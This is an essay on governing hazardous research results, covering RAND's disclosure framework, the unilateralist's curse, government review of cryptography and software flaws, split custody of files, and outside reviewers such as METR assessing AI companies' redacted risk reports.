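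Journal editors have some experience as gatekeepers. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how a group of scientific journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for easily misused information and to seek outside advice on them, after two studies that some people thought could help weapons developers. But editors receive a paper only after the researchers have done the work, and an author rejected by one journal can submit to another.

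An international body would be the most widely trusted holder, and it suits a danger like mirror bacteria, which no country wants and which every country must help prevent. It would be a poor place to keep the details of a working attack, because any government with access could leak them, and one of those governments may be the one the defenders are worried about.

None of these organizations is good at everything, so it makes sense to divide the work. The discoverers understand the weakness best, so they should tell whoever can repair it. A trustee should keep the details, and people with no stake in the discovery should hear appeals from applicants the trustee rejects. A security agency can advise on who is likely to attack, but it doesn't need to hold the only copy of the details to do so. Nuclear weapon designs are an exception, because the law already gives the government control of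 them.

### RAND's disclosure framework

The discoverers' institution usually makes the first decision about who should hold the details, but it often has no procedure for doing so. Atanda and colleagues wrote one for the Meselson Center after searching the literature, consulting RAND's experts and trying out their questions on real projects. Their procedure covers only hazardous information, so a laboratory that handles germs would need further rules.

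1. Before the project, the lead researcher fills in a short form, usually in less than 30 minutes, on whether the work might produce hazardous information. If the answer is "yes" or "maybe", the researcher describes the harm, who might cause it, how to reduce the risk and what benefits the information could bring. The center's leaders then approve the project, change it or stop it.
2. During the project, the team fills in a longer form of 16 questions, which takes about an hour. The deadline is eight weeks after the start or the project's midpoint, whichever comes first. The team scores some of its answers from 1 to 5, four of them for likelihood and four for consequences.
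3. The team averages each set of scores, converts the averages into what the framework calls "anchored" scores, and looks up the result in a five-by-five matrix.
4. When the work is finished but not yet published, the team fills in both forms again, in case the project has produced a hazard that nobody expected.

The likelihood scale comes from a standard that American intelligence analysts use, and runs from "almost no chance" to "almost certainly". The impact scale runs from negligible to catastrophic. Each of the matrix's 25 cells belongs to one of four risk groups, and each group has a recommended decision:

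| Risk group | Recommended decision |
|---|---|
| Low | Continue, with no restrictions |
| Intermediate | Continue, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Continue, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

The center's leaders use the matrix only as a guide. They also weigh the benefits and read the team's written answers. If a case is new, severe or hard to judge, they can convene an independent review entity, a board of experts from inside and outside the organization. The board can recommend full publication, restricted sharing, publication with parts removed, or no research at all, but the leaders make the decision.

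#### An invented example

Suppose a team wants to know how well 40 universities lock the storerooms where they keep bacteria for teaching. On the first form, the team answers "maybe", because a list of unlocked rooms could help a thief. The leaders approve the project because the likely harm is small, since the bacteria are cheap and harmless, and the universities would benefit from learning which locks to fix.

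Six weeks later, the team has found 12 rooms with broken locks. It scores the four likelihood questions 3, 4, 3 and 2, averaging 3, and the consequence questions 2, 2, 1 and 3, averaging 2. If the anchored scores are also 3 and 2, the project is in the intermediate group, so the team can report that 12 of the 40 rooms had broken locks but should leave out the names of the universities and how it found the rooms. It tells the 12 universities privately. At the end of the project, someone filling in the forms again notices that the photographs in the draft show room numbers, and the team removes them.

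#### The limits of self-assessment

The team in this example could answer every question honestly and still get the wrong result, because they would have no reason to know if the same keys also opened rooms with dangerous germs, which would make the consequences far more serious. Similarly, the researchers who altered the mousepox virus and the chemists who used a drug-discovery model to design poisons were experts in their own fields who had not been thinking about weapons. A form helps people describe a danger they suspect, but someone from another field may have to point it out first.

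Researchers also have a stake in the answer. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that self-regulation can fall short in biosecurity and describe the review board as a safeguard. But the leaders who want the project to succeed decide whether to convene the board and can overrule it. The board would be more independent if outside members could call a meeting, or if it reviewed a random sample of the projects whose researchers answered "no".

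Averaging consequence scores can also hide a catastrophic possibility, because scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 average 2, just as four scores of 2 do. Atanda and colleagues point out that the lowest likelihood category can include both a 0.01 percent chance and a 1 percent chance. For an event that would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths would be 100 at the lower chance and 10,000 at the higher. They advise reviewers to calculate expected harm directly for unlikely but severe events, which include most of the attacks in this field.

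### When several people hold the same result

RAND's procedure governs one organization, but several may have the same result, and any of them can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that releasing a result would do more harm than good, and that each of *N* holders independently has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them releases it is:

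1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each of five holders has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With ten holders it is 65 percent. This can happen even if no holder is selfish or careless, because the one with the most optimistic view of publication decides for all of them, and the more holders there are, the more likely that one is to be wrong.

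Bostrom and colleagues cite the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible example. In 1939 he realized that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb and told colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

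Holders who can talk to one another can compare their reasons or take a vote. This is harder with an information hazard, because comparing reasons may spread the dangerous information, and the holders may not know who the others are. A holder who can't consult anyone can still be more cautious. He can ask whether publishing would still seem wise if he knew that every other holder had decided against it, since his decision changes the outcome only in that case. In one version of the model, a lone holder should publish whenever the expected benefit seems above zero, but each of four holders should publish only when it seems to exceed the size of a typical error.

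Within a country, a law can give one body the power to decide. But if every country has its own law, the most permissive government decides for the world. The American ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research has this weakness.

#### The opposite mistake

The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one reviewer can block a release. If five reviewers must all approve a useful release, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41 percent chance that it will be blocked. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

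James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told a National Academies workshop that reviewers' opinions had ranged widely when Twist and Microsoft wrote up a pilot project on DNA screening. He said the most cautious reviewers could have outsized influence, because authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. He wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards, so that reviewers would have to explain and defend their objections.

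A single holder can also suppress a result without anyone else knowing there was a decision to make. Wrongful suppression is usually harder to notice than wrongful release, because the people who would have built a defense don't know the result exists. Institutions that count only their leaks as mistakes will therefore become too secretive.

#### Whether the curse matters in practice

Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not at all clear their advice would have improved history. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access presumably would not have. But they add that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget those who did damage. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats their admission as a concession that the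 historical record is against them, which is more than they concede.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks society often has other ways of catching mistakes. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new malaria drug does little harm, because many later tests are designed to find its side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where later checks are missing or untested. Research on catastrophic attacks often involves all three, so the case for caution is much stronger here than in science generally. That case applies more to attack details than to warnings, which can help to catch mistakes.

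### Two American precedents

One way to prevent several holders from acting separately is to have the government review their results. The National Security Agency (NSA) tried this with cryptography after university researchers began inventing strong encryption in the 1970s. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the IEEE, an engineering society, scheduled a symposium in 1977 with several important papers on the subject. According to the Encryption Compendium, an online collection of summaries, the researchers considered weak commercial cryptography a threat to national security, while NSA feared that foreign countries would use the researchers' work to hide messages from American intelligence. The researchers discussed their work in public anyway.

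The NSA had few legal tools to stop academic cryptographers from publishing. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes a law from the 1920s against publishing information about diplomatic codes, and the 1946 law that made nuclear weapon information secret. Neither gave the agency general control over academic cryptography. The NSA asked Congress for a new law and did not get one.

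In 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group recommended voluntary review instead. Researchers could send NSA a paper before publishing it, and could still publish if the agency objected. This let the agency warn researchers who had unknowingly come close to something dangerous. It also left the final decision with people who had no stake in reading foreign messages.

Voluntary review, however, could not bind researchers who refused to take part or worked abroad. The reviewing agency also has trouble explaining its objections, because the explanation may be more sensitive than the paper. An author who hears only "please don't publish this" can't tell whether the agency wants to protect the public or its own spying, but does learn that the paper has touched on something important. The rules that the NSA was reportedly considering in December 2026 would let it see AI companies' discoveries earlier,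 but would not solve this problem.

When the American government knows about a software flaw, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the software company, so that it can repair the flaw, or to keep the flaw secret and use it against foreign targets. The choice depends heavily on how soon someone else is likely to find the flaw.

Suppose that keeping a flaw secret for a year would give American spies information worth $10 million, and that outsiders would do $50 million of damage if they found it. If outsiders find such flaws once every two years on average, the chance of rediscovery within the year is 39 percent and the expected damage is about $20 million, so the government should disclose the flaw. If they find them once every ten years, the expected damage is less than $5 million, which is less than the information is worth. These figures are invented,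 and a real decision would also involve lives and alliances that are hard to price.

The officials who want to use a flaw can usually estimate its value to them. The damage from keeping it secret would fall on hospitals, businesses and foreign citizens, whom the government can't consult without revealing the flaw. Someone involved in the decision therefore needs to represent them. Officials should also regularly reweigh the flaw's value against the potential damage, because better AI tools make it more likely that someone else will find it. A weakness in the mathematics of cryptography takes years to fix, which is a reason to disclose it earlier, or at least to say what people should switch to.

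### Outside checks on withheld evidence

A holder that can't publish its evidence can let an outsider read it and report whether it supports the conclusion. AI companies have begun to do this. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and saw it with and without redactions. METR found that the reasons Anthropic gave publicly justified the redactions on balance, and that the published version marked the redactions accurately.

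A year later, Anthropic gave METR much more access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. This arrangement could also work for research on attacks.

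Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, which is much better than giving them a redacted document that looks complete.

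METR was also willing to disagree with Anthropic publicly, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to keep its access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

Even so, the public has to take METR's word for the most important evidence, and METR wrote that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. A second reviewer might have read it differently. When evidence is ambiguous, two reviewers who write their conclusions separately would be a much better check than one, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

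Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company. It also describes giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A company that grants such access can usually withdraw it, so a reviewer with no financial tie to the company may still hesitate to offend it. A law or a long contract that guaranteed access would reduce that pressure.

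#### The British committee's request

Independent review may not satisfy a government that had no part in choosing the reviewer. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full METR report, and Anthropic refused on December 4. White (2026), the company's head for the United Kingdom and Ireland, accepted in the reply that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

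Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish commercial information doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that promises confidentiality. He is right to distinguish the two, but members of Parliament would need somewhere secure to keep the report and experts to explain it. Anthropic could let one or two advisers chosen by the committee read it on the company's premises and report back, without giving anyone a copy.

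Three months before the dispute, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. White's letter says the company values its work with Britain's AI Security Institute. If an American company and a friendly government have this much trouble agreeing on access, a Chinese official is unlikely to accept an American reviewer's word about a secret attack.

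The American public has a similar interest in the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wished that Anthropic had redacted less, but thought the redactions were acceptable if the report would not have been released without them. He also suggested that Congress subpoena the company and read the full version. Lawmakers are a useful audience because they can act on what they learn. If the research found a working attack, though, they would need only the conclusion and the reviewer's reasons for believing it.

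### Split custody and expiry dates

Under split custody, the discoverers encrypt the dangerous file and divide the key among several holders, so that no single person or organization can open it. They can divide the key into five pieces so that any three restore it but two reveal nothing about it. A thief would then have to rob three organizations, and one overconfident holder could not release the file.

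The number of pieces required determines which mistake is more likely. The table assumes five holders who judge independently, each with a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a harmful release and a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing a useful one:

| Holders who must agree | Chance of a wrongful release | Chance of wrongful suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
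| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five holders reduces both risks to less than 1 percent. A group that considers a leak much worse than a delay might require four. The calculation is too optimistic if the holders make the same mistakes. In the extreme case where all five rely on one misleading briefing, the risk is still 10 percent under any rule. It therefore helps to choose holders with different expertise and, if possible, from different countries.

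Split custody protects files, but the researchers can still remember what was in them. The Nth Country physicists, for example, could have redrawn their design even if the original had been split among several safes. Split custody works best for material that nobody can remember in full, such as thousands of redesigned protein sequences or a large computer program. It can slow defenders in an emergency, so the holders need to agree in advance how quickly they will answer a request.

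An expiry date on secrecy helps prevent holders from keeping information secret long after the reason has gone. The government released parts of the Nth Country summary about 30 years after the experiment, and only because a private archive asked for them. If officials had been required to renew the secrecy every five years, they would at least have had to explain it more often.

Automatic publication on a fixed date would be reckless for many results. It suits an ordinary software flaw because the company can fix the flaw before then. Instructions for making a dangerous organism may become more hazardous as equipment gets cheaper and more people learn to use it. On the set date, people who did not make the original decision should review such results, and the secrecy should end unless they find a current reason to renew it. For a weakness in cryptography, the review could happen once most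 users have switched to a safer system, although protecting messages that adversaries have already copied might justify keeping the method secret for longer.

Independent laboratories should have a deadline for testing a claim, even if the details stay secret. With a six-month deadline, the error about botulinum toxin H could have been corrected much earlier.
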